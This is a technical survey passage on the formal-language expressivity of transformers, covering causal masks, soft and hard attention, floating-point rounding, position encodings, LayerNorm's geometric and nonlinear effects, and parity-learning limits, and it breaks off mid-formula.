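### What hard attention recognises

Formal language theory can answer that question exactly. A language here is a set of strings, and a network recognises it if it accepts every string in the set, whatever its length, and rejects all others. A language is regular if a machine with finitely many states can recognise it by reading each string one letter at a time. Strings with an even number of $b$'s form a regular language because the machine needs only two states, switching between them at every $b$.

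Some regular languages are star-free, which means that you can build them from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without the star that means "repeat any number of times". The language $(ab)^*$, made up of $ab$, $abab$ and so on, is star-free although it is written with a star, because its strings are exactly the ones that don't begin with $b$, don't end with $a$, and never contain $aa$ or $bb$. The language $(aa)^*$, made up of strings of $a$'s with even length, is not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2.

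Linear temporal logic describes the star-free languages through statements about positions. Its main operator is "since". For example, "this letter is #, and every letter has been $b$ since an earlier #" is true at the last position of exactly those strings that end with a #, any number of $b$'s, and another #.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that transformers with a strict causal mask recognise the star-free languages and no others. Their networks have no position encodings and use unique hard attention, in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring token and breaks ties by position.

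Attention can compute "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" by having each token attend to the most recent earlier token where $\psi$ holds or $\varphi$ fails, and copy whether $\psi$ holds there. If $\psi$ holds there, $\varphi$ has held at every token in between, so the statement is true. If it doesn't, $\varphi$ has failed more recently than $\psi$ last held, so the statement is false.

The equivalence with temporal logic also shows that, for every $k$, there is a language that $k+1$ layers can recognise and $k$ layers cannot. One such language consists of the strings that contain $k+1$ consecutive $a$'s once you delete every $c$. LayerNorm doesn't change which languages the network can recognise in this setting. Yang, Chiang and Angluin represent "true" as $(1,0)$ and "false" as $(0,1)$, so suitable gains and biases can cancel LayerNorm's effect, as with the mirrored vectors described earlier.

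### What soft attention recognises

Soft attention averages over tokens and has no rule for picking the most recent match. Li and Cotterell prove that this greatly limits transformers with fixed numerical precision. With a strict causal mask and no position encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that you can define with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position".

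Even that operator takes some work to implement, because very small weights round to zero. If weights below 0.001 became zero, a token could give positive weight to at most 1,000 others. If more than 1,000 tokens tied for the highest score, each one's share would be below 0.001, so the head would give them all zero weight.

Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer. Here is their example of a head whose weights vanish as soon as two tokens tie. It has to work out, at each of five positions, whether some property held earlier:

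| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property holds here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 finds it earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above (a flag) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 finds an earlier flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer finds something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 fails at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier tokens tie. But it sets flags only at positions where it still works, so there are never too many flags for layer 2. Together, the two layers give the right answer at every position.

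Equivalently, a language belongs to this class if some finite-state machine recognises it without ever returning to a state it has left. Algebraists call these languages $\mathcal R$-trivial. A machine for "begins with $b$" enters an accepting or rejecting state at the first letter and stays there. A machine for "ends with $b$" has to keep returning to earlier states as $b$'s and other letters alternate, so the network can't recognise that language. The two languages are mirror images, and the difference comes from the direction of the mask. If the mask were reversed and the output read at a token placed before the text, the network could recognise "ends with $b$" but not "begins with $b$".

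To test the theorem, Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each language got 15 runs, with five random seeds at each of three learning rates. The accuracies include:

| Language | In the predicted class? | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with $b$ | yes | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Contains $a$ | yes | 100.0% | 88.8% |
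| Contains $a$ and, somewhere later, $b$ | yes | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Ends with $b$ | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Contains $ab$ as adjacent letters | no | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| $(ab)^*$ | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Even number of $b$'s | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Some $a$'s, then equally many $b$'s | no | 83.3% | 53.6% |

An LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads one letter at a time, reached 100% on all of these tasks in its best run, so the training data were enough to learn them.

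The results match the theory strikingly well, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. The models used 32-bit numbers, and the strings were too short for attention weights to vanish. Every finite set of strings also belongs to the predicted class, so for each language in the table, some transformer, perhaps a huge one, correctly classifies all strings of up to 500 letters. The failures therefore show what these small networks learned to generalise, but don't prove that the networks lacked the capacity to recognise the languages.

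The output is also read at an extra end token. If it were read at the last letter, the network would easily recognise "ends with $b$", because the residual connection keeps that letter available.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* studies models with soft attention and floating-point numbers that read their input through unmasked layers. They recognise exactly the commutative star-free languages, in which membership depends only on how many times each letter occurs, counted up to some cap. These models can check for exactly five $a$'s, but not for more $a$'s than $b$'s. A machine that counts up to a cap never returns to an earlier state, so all these languages also belong to Li and Cotterell's class. That class also contains "begins with $b$", which the unmasked models cannot recognise. In this setting, a strict causal mask on the input therefore lets the models recognise more languages without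 losing any.

### When rounding changes the class

*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that the result for soft attention depends on how the computer computes the sums. Li and Cotterell round the weights before averaging. Nowak and colleagues instead model attention as two running totals, $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j$ and $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$. The head updates both from left to right and divides the first by the second at the end. Single-pass algorithms such as FlashAttention also keep running totals.

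As a toy example, suppose numbers have three significant bits, so that 9 rounds to 8 and 17 rounds to 16, and every token adds 1 to the second total. After eight tokens, the second total stays at 8, because $8+1$ rounds back to 8. The first total can still change. If it is 0 or 1 and the next two tokens have values 16 and $-16$, it becomes 16 in both cases, then 0. These two tokens erase the head's memory, and a later token with value 1 can then set the first total to 1.

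With erasable memory, a head can keep track of the most recent event. Nowak and colleagues prove that such transformers recognise only star-free languages, and that they recognise all of them if the parts of the network between the heads can compute any function between finite sets of values. They can then recognise "ends with $b$", but they cannot count modulo 2 at any depth, width or number of heads. If the head ignores every token whose contribution is too small to change the second total, it can no longer erase anything, and the transformers are again limited to Li and Cotterell's smaller class.

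So the mask alone doesn't determine the class. But the larger class relies on rounding errors, which a network would have to learn to exploit. Li and Cotterell's models ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and their results on "ends with $b$" give no sign that the models learned to do this.

The mask matters again when layers differ. If the attention window shows each token only its predecessor, a network recognises only definite languages, where membership depends on a fixed number of final letters. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses temporal logic to study local attention and, according to Nowak and colleagues, arrives at the same classes. Both works also find that combining window layers with the more restricted kind of soft attention lets a network recognise languages that neither recognises alone.

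Narrowing the mask in some layers can add expressivity, even though it removes connections between positions. For example, to recognize strings that contain $ab$ as adjacent letters, a layer with a window mask marks each $b$ whose predecessor is $a$, and a layer with the full causal mask checks whether any mark exists.

### Strict and non-strict masks

A strict mask also adds expressivity by preventing each token from attending to itself. In a string that begins with $bb$, under a non-strict mask, the first $b$ attends only to itself and the second attends to two identical copies of $b$. Both averages equal $v_b$, so the two tokens have the same vector after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer, which means the network can't distinguish them.

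Under a strict mask, the first $b$ has nothing to attend to and gets the zero vector, while the second gets $v_b$. The residual connection carries each token's own letter forward. The strict mask therefore keeps a token's identity separate from information about the tokens before it, which a non-strict average mixes together.

Li and Cotterell trained both versions on this language. The strict model reached 100.0% in its best run and 96.3% on average, compared with 95.8% and 74.4% for the non-strict model. They also prove that fixed-precision transformers with soft attention are strictly less expressive with non-strict masks than with strict ones.

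Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that hard-attention networks with non-strict masks recognise exactly the star-free languages in which repeating a letter next to itself, or removing such a repetition, never changes membership. The language $(a^+b^+)^*$, alternating blocks of $a$'s and $b$'s of any length, meets this condition, but $(ab)^*$ doesn't, because it contains $ab$ and not $aab$.

Deployed language models generally use non-strict masks, but soft attention can easily overcome this limitation if the input begins with a start token. The first $b$ can then average over two tokens, one of which is a $b$, and the second over three tokens, two of which are $b$s, so their vectors differ. Yang, Chiang and Angluin point out this similarity between strict masks and start tokens. It explains why earlier experimenters found that transformers failed on nested brackets without a start token and succeeded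 with one.

### Position encodings and deployed models

The exact results for transformers without position encodings are as follows:

| Work | Attention and mask | Arithmetic | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chiang and Angluin | unique hard, strict causal | exact | star-free |
| Yang, Chiang and Angluin | unique hard, non-strict | exact | star-free, unaffected by repeated letters |
| Li and Cotterell | soft, strict causal | fixed precision, rounds weights first | $\mathcal R$-trivial |
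| Nowak and colleagues | soft, causal | floating point, sums left to right | star-free |
| Nowak and colleagues | window of one earlier token | finite precision | definite |
| *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* | soft, unmasked input | floating point, sums in increasing order | commutative star-free |

Unique hard attention is an idealisation that ordinary models don't use. Yang, Chiang and Angluin defend it by arguing that trained models often concentrate their attention on very few tokens, but they say their results don't apply to softmax attention. Summing strictly from left to right is also a simplification, since fast implementations process tokens in blocks. Apart from the encoder-decoder models, the networks in the table answer in a single pass. Most current language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this makes them strictly more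 powerful.

The assumption furthest from practice is that the transformer has no position encodings, because encodings can supply order without a mask. Lin and Barcelo state that an unmasked hard-attention transformer with suitable encodings can simulate a masked one. They place no restriction on the encodings and allow unlimited precision.

The mask matters again when there are only finitely many different position encodings. Consider the task of recognizing strings in which all $a$'s come before all $b$'s. In a long enough string, two positions before the last must share an encoding. Take a sorted string with $a$ at the earlier of these positions and $b$ at the later one, then swap the two letters. The string is no longer sorted, but unmasked softmax attention produces the same output because it receives the same collection of letter-encoding pairs. Yang, Chiang and Angluin make this argument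 for hard attention, though a rule that breaks ties by position could distinguish the two strings. With a causal mask, a transformer can solve the task without any encodings, because the end token only has to register whether some $a$ has an earlier $b$.

Fixed precision allows only finitely many encodings, so the argument applies in principle to every real unmasked transformer that encodes absolute position. It matters little in practice, because two 16-bit coordinates have about four billion combinations, far more than the number of positions in any current context window. At the lengths people use, encodings can supply the order information that the mask would otherwise provide.

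Once networks have position encodings, the connections that a causal mask removes limit what they can represent. Kolaitis and Sengupta, whose definitions include position encodings, state that unmasked encoders recognise strictly more languages than causal decoders that can't write intermediate steps. This is compatible with the gains from masking in the table, because the mask is those networks' only source of information about token order.

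Position encodings also change what a causal network can do. Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that a hard-attention network can recognize $(aa)^*$ if it has sinusoidal encodings that repeat after a whole number of positions, since one of them can alternate between odd and even positions. For soft attention at fixed precision, Li and Cotterell prove that adding encodings is equivalent to adding statements about positions to the logic. They leave open which statements the common encodings provide, including rotary ones, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Until that is known, a failure on "ends with $b$" in a model without encodings is weak evidence about a deployed model that has them.

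## The case that LayerNorm widens what attention can select and compute

A mask determines which tokens an attention head can draw on. The head weights those tokens by their scores, which depend on where the keys lie. LayerNorm moves the vectors that become keys onto a sphere. Brody and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for a head to average over all tokens equally and lets it pick out any single one.

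They write the score with both learned matrices on one side. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the row vectors that enter the attention step, then

$$s_{ij}=\left(\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\cdot x_j .$$

They call the bracketed expression the query and $x_j$ itself the key, so their keys have the full width of the model rather than the smaller width of a head.

### Attending to every token equally

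After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, every key is orthogonal to $(1,\dots,1)$. A query that points along $(1,\dots,1)$ therefore has a dot product of 0 with every key, so the softmax gives all tokens the same weight and the head outputs the average of the value vectors.

One use for this is the majority task, in which the model has to output the most frequent token. Take the tokens $a,b,b,c,b$ and give $a$, $b$ and $c$ the value vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The average over the five tokens is $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$, and its largest coordinate corresponds to $b$.

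Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task, with $d=8$, a single head and 584 parameters. Each example had 50 tokens from 20 classes. They compared ordinary LayerNorm with a variant that leaves out the mean subtraction, with ten runs of each. Both versions learned the task, but the variant needed three times as many training steps. With ordinary LayerNorm, the queries turned towards $(1,\dots,1)$ during training, as the explanation predicts.

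The derivation leaves out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias, but the result still holds when they are included. A query with coordinates $1/\gamma_i$ cancels the gains if none is 0, and the bias adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

A linear layer could replace the subtraction, and a head with $W_Q=0$ gives every key a score of 0 even without the subtraction. The experiment is therefore evidence about how fast a very small model learns. Brody and colleagues found the effect less evident in larger models, and suggest that models with more dimensions learn other ways to compute a majority.

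RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so it does not guarantee that a query along $(1,\dots,1)$ gives all keys the same score. This may matter little in practice. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven language models and measured the angle between the hidden vectors and $(1,\dots,1)$. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the average was 90.01°. In four of the five models with LayerNorm, it was between 88.7° and 89.9° before normalisation, so subtracting the mean removed almost nothing. The exception was GPT-2 XL at 101.5°, but a vector at that angle has only about 4% of its squared length along $(1,\dots,1)$.

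High dimension alone explains most of this, since a random vector with 4,096 coordinates is usually within a degree or two of perpendicular to any fixed direction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is redundant, and their measurements support that well for inference in models of the size they studied (up to 8 billion parameters). They didn't train matched pairs of models, so they provide less evidence about whether the subtraction speeds up learning.

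### Keys that no query can select

The argument about scaling is stronger. Consider four keys in two dimensions:

$$k_1=(2,0),\quad k_2=(-1,2),\quad k_3=(-1,-2),\quad k_4=(0.2,0.1).$$

The first three form a triangle, and $k_4$ lies inside it. It is a weighted average of the corners:

$$k_4=0.4\,k_1+0.325\,k_2+0.275\,k_3 .$$

Scores are linear in the key, so for any query the score of $k_4$ is the same weighted average of the other three scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so $k_4$ never has the highest score on its own. It ties for the highest only when the query is the zero vector. Brody and colleagues state that, in any number of dimensions, no nonzero query gives the highest score to a key in the interior of the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them).

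Such a key still gets some attention, but in this example no query can give $k_4$ a weight above 0.252, barely more than the 0.25 it gets when all four keys have equal weight.

Now scale every key to length 1, keeping its direction, and use the scaled $k_4$ as the query:

| Original key | Scaled to length 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.894 |
| $(-1,2)$ | $(-0.447,0.894)$ | 0 |
| $(-1,-2)$ | $(-0.447,-0.894)$ | −0.8 |
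| $(0.2,0.1)$ | $(0.894,0.447)$ | 1 |

The key $k_4$ gets the highest score. The same method works for every key on a sphere, because the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 only if they coincide. Multiplying the query by a large number widens the gaps between the scores. With a factor of 10, $k_4$ gets a weight of 0.74, and with a factor of 44, it gets 0.99.

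RMSNorm keeps this property because it also does the scaling. LayerNorm still has the property when its gain and bias are included, as long as no gain is 0. The gain and bias turn the sphere into a shifted ellipsoid, and no point on the surface of an ellipsoid lies inside the convex hull of other points on it.

To see how often unselectable keys occur in practice, Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer model with GPT-2's architecture but only 8 dimensions on Wikipedia. They then examined the vectors entering each attention step on 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The percentages of unselectable keys were:

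| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without scaling | 51.0 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Model trained with LayerNorm, before each LayerNorm | 44.8 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 26.1 |
| The same model, after each LayerNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so the first two rows are the informative ones. They show that training doesn't by itself keep keys out of the hull, at least in 8 dimensions. On film reviews, the unselectable tokens in a model without LayerNorm included content words such as "talent", "power" and "entertainment".

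The model without scaling also had a higher loss, but this is weak evidence that unselectable keys caused it, because scaling affects optimisation too. The theorem limits only what one attention step can do with given vectors, so the rest of the network may be able to compensate. For example, an earlier layer can lengthen an important vector until it lies outside the hull of the others.

Brody and colleagues expect scaling to matter less in wide models, where a vector is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others. A rough calculation with random keys supports this. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a key serves as its own query, its score in 64 dimensions is around 64. The other scores have a standard deviation of about 8, so the highest among a million competitors would be near 39. In 8 dimensions, the key's own score is around 8, below the highest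 score of about 9 among a thousand competitors. This may partly explain why the GPT-2 models still worked after LayerNorm's division was removed. However, keys in trained models aren't random, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how they behave.

### Heads narrower than the model

The theorem allows the query to be any vector of the model's width. A real head can't produce every such query, because the rank of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is at most the head dimension, which is smaller than the model's width. The head therefore scores only a projection of the keys, and projecting points from a sphere can put some of them inside the convex hull of the others.

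Suppose the head in the example reads only the first coordinate. The scaled keys become

$$1,\quad -0.447,\quad -0.447,\quad 0.894 ,$$

and the query is a single number. If it is positive, $k_1$ wins. If it is negative, $k_2$ and $k_3$ tie for first place. The fourth key lies between the others, so it can't win, although LayerNorm has scaled it correctly. A head that read the direction of $k_4$ instead could select it, but a one-dimensional head can only ever pick the two extremes along its direction.

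Brody and colleagues measured the zeros in their table at full width, so those zeros don't guarantee that any particular head can select every token. Some current models normalise the keys again inside each head, after the projection. This restores the guarantee at the head's width for all keys that still point in different directions.

Whether several narrow heads can make up for one wide one is a harder problem. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, study it with a task that suits normalised vectors: given a query point and several other points on a sphere, return the point nearest to the query. For unit vectors,

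$$\|x-y\|^2=2-2\,x\cdot y ,$$

so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. A single head as wide as the model can therefore do the task to any accuracy, however many points there are.

Narrow heads do much worse. With width $d$ and heads of dimension $r$, the number of heads needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly like $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$, even when there are only two points to choose from. The proof lets each head compute its weights from the narrowed keys in any way, so normalising those keys again doesn't help. Narrow heads do worse because each one selects using only its own narrowed keys, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs after selection rather than their scores before it. In practice, heads have stayed at 64 to 128 dimensions while model widths have grown from 512 to 8,192.

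Amsel and colleagues also note limits to this result. Adding a second, nonlinear layer reduces the number of heads needed to a polynomial in $d$ when there are few points, though they conjecture that long contexts require full width. They also cite a proof that a head dimension of about $\log N$ is enough to represent any sparse attention pattern over $N$ tokens. Their task is demanding because the points are spread evenly over the sphere, so every dimension matters equally. A narrow head can be enough if the information it needs lies in a few dimensions.

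### LayerNorm as a nonlinear layer

LayerNorm also computes something on each token separately. Any stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, and a linear layer can't solve exclusive or, in which $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ belong to one class and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to the other. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, show that adding LayerNorm is enough. A slightly simplified version of their construction first maps $(x,y)$ to $(x-y,1)$ and then scales the result to length 1:

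| Input | After the linear map | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ | $(-0.71,0.71)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(0.71,0.71)$ |

The second coordinate is 1 for the first class and 0.71 for the other, so a threshold separates them. LayerNorm with three coordinates can do this two-dimensional scaling, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension.

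When this step is repeated, each round starts with all the data points on a line and takes the leftmost point and the next one with the same label. It shifts the line so that these two are equally far from the origin on opposite sides, lifts it above the origin, and scales every point to length 1. The two points now have the same height, so keeping only the height merges them. Ni and colleagues prove that, with two classes, this never merges points with different labels. With $m$ points, at most $m-2$ rounds leave one point per class. A network of linear layers and LayerNorm with three neurons per layer can therefore fit any labelling of $m$ points, given a number of layers proportional to $m$. Ni and colleagues add that their bounds are still very loose.

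They also tested how much such networks learn to memorise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they replaced the labels with random ones, so that a network could only do well by memorising. A linear classifier reached 18.51% accuracy on the training images, and the best network with LayerNorm reached 55.85%. When they split the 256 neurons of each layer into 32 groups and normalised each group separately, an eight-layer network memorised every label.

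The MLPs and the softmax in a transformer are already nonlinear, so LayerNorm's nonlinearity may add little. When Ni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with the grouped version in an ordinary translation model, the BLEU score rose only from 35.01 to 35.23.

LayerNorm's unlimited amplification at $\varepsilon=0$ also lets its output jump, which a ReLU network's output can't do. As $t$ rises past 0, LayerNorm's output for $(t,-t)$ switches from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. An MLP with finite weights has a limited slope, so it can produce these two outputs only for inputs separated by some gap. In a wider vector, the other coordinates would also affect LayerNorm's divisor, so Yang and colleagues first use an MLP to clip every coordinate to $\pm\delta$, and LayerNorm then turns them all into $\pm1$. This lets the network compare two nearly equal numbers, which matters for tasks such as parity on long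 strings.

### Learning the power method

The power method is an old algorithm for finding the direction in which a set of data vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ extends furthest, known as the leading principal component. It starts with a random vector $a$ and repeats two steps:

$$a\;\leftarrow\;Sa=\sum_i (x_i\cdot a)\,x_i ,\qquad a\;\leftarrow\;\frac{a}{\|a\|} .$$

The matrix $S$ multiplies each of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 3 and the next is 1, a vector that starts with equal parts of the two eigenvectors has them in the ratio 3 to 1 after one round, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. The division keeps the length at 1.

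The first step is attention without the softmax, with $x_i\cdot a$ as the score and $x_i$ as the value vector. Normalisation supplies the second. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, study a transformer that applies one such layer $L$ times with the same parameters. It has no softmax or MLP, and its "LayerNorm" only divides by the length, as RMSNorm does up to a constant. They prove that under gradient descent each layer computes

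$$a\;\leftarrow\;\frac{a+\rho\,Sa}{\|a+\rho\,Sa\|} ,$$

where the number $\rho$ keeps growing during training. The lone $a$ comes from the residual connection, and as $\rho$ grows it matters less and less. In the limit, the model runs exactly $L$ rounds of the power method, although its training objective only measured how close the final answer was to a leading principal component.

Without normalisation, a large $\rho$ would make the output far too long, so training settles on a moderate value and the residual $a$ still slows the algorithm. This happens even if the training target is the correct result of each round. For three-dimensional data with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 1 and $Sa$ as the target, Wu, Zhang and Cao's formula gives $\rho=6/11$. Each layer then multiplies the tangent of the angle between $a$ and the correct direction by 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the power method. After ten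 layers, the tangent is about 280 times larger than it would be with normalisation. In their experiments with 16-dimensional data, the loss fell to nearly 0 with normalisation and levelled off above 0 without it.

Part of this gap comes from training. A single layer without normalisation can represent the target $Sa$ exactly. The vector $a$ can attend to itself and contribute $-a$, which cancels the residual connection. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution from the theorem's starting point, because the parameters it needs start at 0 with zero gradient. The cancellation also works only while $a$ has length 1, so it fails in the next layer unless something rescales the vector.

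A layer without normalisation, softmax or an MLP only adds and multiplies, so no choice of parameters lets it compute the normalised vector $Sa/\|Sa\|$, which requires dividing by a length that changes with the input. MLPs relax this limit. Wu, Zhang and Cao cite a construction by He and colleagues (2025) in which transformers with ReLU and no LayerNorm approximate the leading principal components, though the method is more complicated than the one learned with normalisation.

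## Whether LayerNorm's gains survive long inputs and limited precision

LayerNorm's ability to enlarge small differences matters most on long inputs, because averaging over more tokens gives each one less influence. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a transformer with soft attention and fixed parameters, changing one earlier symbol in an input of $n$ tokens moves the output at the last token by at most a constant times $1/n$.

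### One symbol among many

With fixed parameters, no attention score can exceed some number $A$ in absolute value. The largest possible attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\le\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

For $A=2$, this is at most about 0.055 with 1,000 tokens and 0.0055 with 10,000. Changing one token therefore shifts what any other token receives from it by an amount of order $1/n$. The proof also assumes that the MLPs and all other operations applied to single tokens are Lipschitz, meaning they can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Because the number of layers is fixed, these operations together multiply the shift by at most a constant.

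Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity but changes the network's output by only $O(1/n)$, so the network can't be confident about both strings. Hahn proves that its cross-entropy, the average penalty for putting too little probability on the correct answer, approaches the level of random guessing as strings get longer. A network could still classify every string correctly by giving the right answer a probability of 0.5001, and Hahn explains that ruling this out would settle an old open problem in complexity theory. The bound also doesn't rule out a confident network for strings up to some fixed length, but it implies that the parameters, or the number of heads and layers, have to grow with that length.

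### A parity network with a fading signal

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer network that correctly computes the parity of a bit string of any length. A start token at position 0 precedes the string, so the number of tokens, $n$, is one more than the number of bits. Position encodings give token $i$ the value $i/n$ and a number that alternates between 1 and $-1$. Let $k$ be the number of ones in the string.

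In the first layer, a head averages over all tokens equally, which gives every token $k/n$ and $1/n$. The MLP at token $i$ then computes

$$\frac1n\Big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\Big],$$

which is $1/n$ if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. Only the token at position $k$ now carries a flag. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's result from the first's. A positive difference means that $k$ is odd.

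For the string 101, $n=4$ and $k=2$, so position 2 carries a flag of 0.25. With a moderate preference (scores of 1 and $-1$), each head gives a favoured position a weight of 0.44 and any other position 0.06. The output is $0.06\times0.25-0.44\times0.25=-0.095$, so the number of ones is even. In general, for even $n$ and scores of $\pm c$, the output is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}.$$

At $n=1{,}000$ and $c=1$, the output logit is about $\pm0.0000015$, so the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its cross-entropy approached 1 bit per string, the same as for a coin toss.

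LayerNorm can restore the network's confidence. An extra layer replaces the output vector with $(s,-s,0,\dots,0)$ before normalisation. With $\varepsilon=0$, LayerNorm turns the first coordinate into $\sqrt{d/2}$ if $s$ is positive and $-\sqrt{d/2}$ if it is negative, however small $s$ was. A single output weight can then be chosen to give any level of confidence at every input length. Hahn's proof doesn't cover this network because LayerNorm with $\varepsilon=0$ jumps as $s$ passes 0 and so isn't Lipschitz.

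### What ε and rounding do to the repair

With a positive $\varepsilon$, the first coordinate becomes

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2s^2/d+\varepsilon}}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\quad\text{for small } s .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, LayerNorm can enlarge a weak signal by a factor of at most 316, which an ordinary weight of 316 could also do. The signal of 0.0000015 grows to only about 0.0005. With a positive $\varepsilon$, LayerNorm is Lipschitz again, so Hahn's bound applies. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, a positive $\varepsilon$ gave lower cross-entropy than no LayerNorm, but the cross-entropy still climbed towards 1 bit as strings got longer. With $\varepsilon=0$, it didn't depend on length. Every implementation they knew of used a positive $\varepsilon$.

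So with LayerNorm as used in practice, the repair works only up to a given length. Without LayerNorm, an output weight of order $n^2$ gives the same confidence up to length $n$.

Even with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, rounding can destroy the signal before LayerNorm enlarges it. The construction has to distinguish $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$, but some of these fractions, like the position labels $1/i$, round to the same number when the text is longer than roughly 2,000 tokens in the standard 16-bit format, or 256 in bfloat16.

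Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, give a general limit on what fixed-precision transformer encoders can recognise. They assume sinusoidal position encodings that repeat after a whole number of positions, and averages that are rounded only at the end. Any language such a network recognises is definable in a logic that counts how many tokens have given properties and compares the counts through linear inequalities. A property can depend on a token's symbol and on the remainder when its position is divided by a fixed number. The limit holds with or without LayerNorm, even when LayerNorm's $\varepsilon$ is 0.

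Parity isn't definable in this logic. Suppose we start with zeros at many positions with the same remainder and change them to ones one at a time. Parity switches at every step, but a fixed collection of linear inequalities can switch between true and false only a limited number of times. So at fixed precision, no choice of $\varepsilon$ lets one network of this kind recognise parity at all lengths.

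What a transformer can compute depends on whether its precision grows with input length. Svete and colleagues prove that transformers with fixed depth, fixed precision and enough blank padding are exactly as powerful as fixed-depth circuits of polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits can't compute parity, by a classical theorem that Hahn cites. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, padded transformers match circuits that also have threshold gates, which can compute parity. Logarithmic growth is slow, since ten extra bits multiply the number of distinct values by about 1,000, but a deployed model's precision doesn't grow with input length.

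### Solutions that training doesn't find

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a network on parity, with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their construction. It failed under every setting they tried. The construction suggests that this is because the output is very sensitive to one parameter, which carries the count from the first layer into the flag and should equal 1. Suppose a string has 500 ones and the parameter is 1.002. The network then computes a count of 501, puts the flag on the wrong token and gives the opposite answer. At 1.001, two neighbouring tokens each get half a flag, and their contributions roughly cancel. When Chiang and Cholak varied this parameter, the loss went up and down so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right value, even starting nearby.

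*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) makes this a general argument. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-symbol changes that would alter its value. For a string of length $n$, parity always has sensitivity $n$, the maximum, while checking whether the string starts with 1 always has sensitivity 1. Hahn and Rofin accept that transformers can express highly sensitive functions, but prove that such transformers are isolated in parameter space. On sufficiently long inputs, tiny changes to the parameters tend to produce a very different and much less sensitive function. Parameter settings that compute highly sensitive functions therefore sit at very sharp minima of the loss.

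Sharpness explains failed training better than Hahn's earlier bound does. If changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ moves the output by only $1/n$, transformers should struggle to learn any task whose answer depends on a single symbol, yet they learn to check the first symbol well. Hahn and Rofin point out that LayerNorm, which the earlier bounds leave out, is one way around the limit for that task.

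Another way around it is to let the scores grow with the length. Chiang and Cholak found that ordinary transformers with LayerNorm learned to check the first symbol on short strings but did badly on long ones. After training on strings of length 10, accuracy at length 1,000 was hardly better than guessing. They then multiplied all attention scores by $\log n$. A lead of 1 in the original score becomes a factor of $n$ after the softmax, so the first token gets a weight of

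$$\frac{n}{n+(n-1)}>\frac12$$

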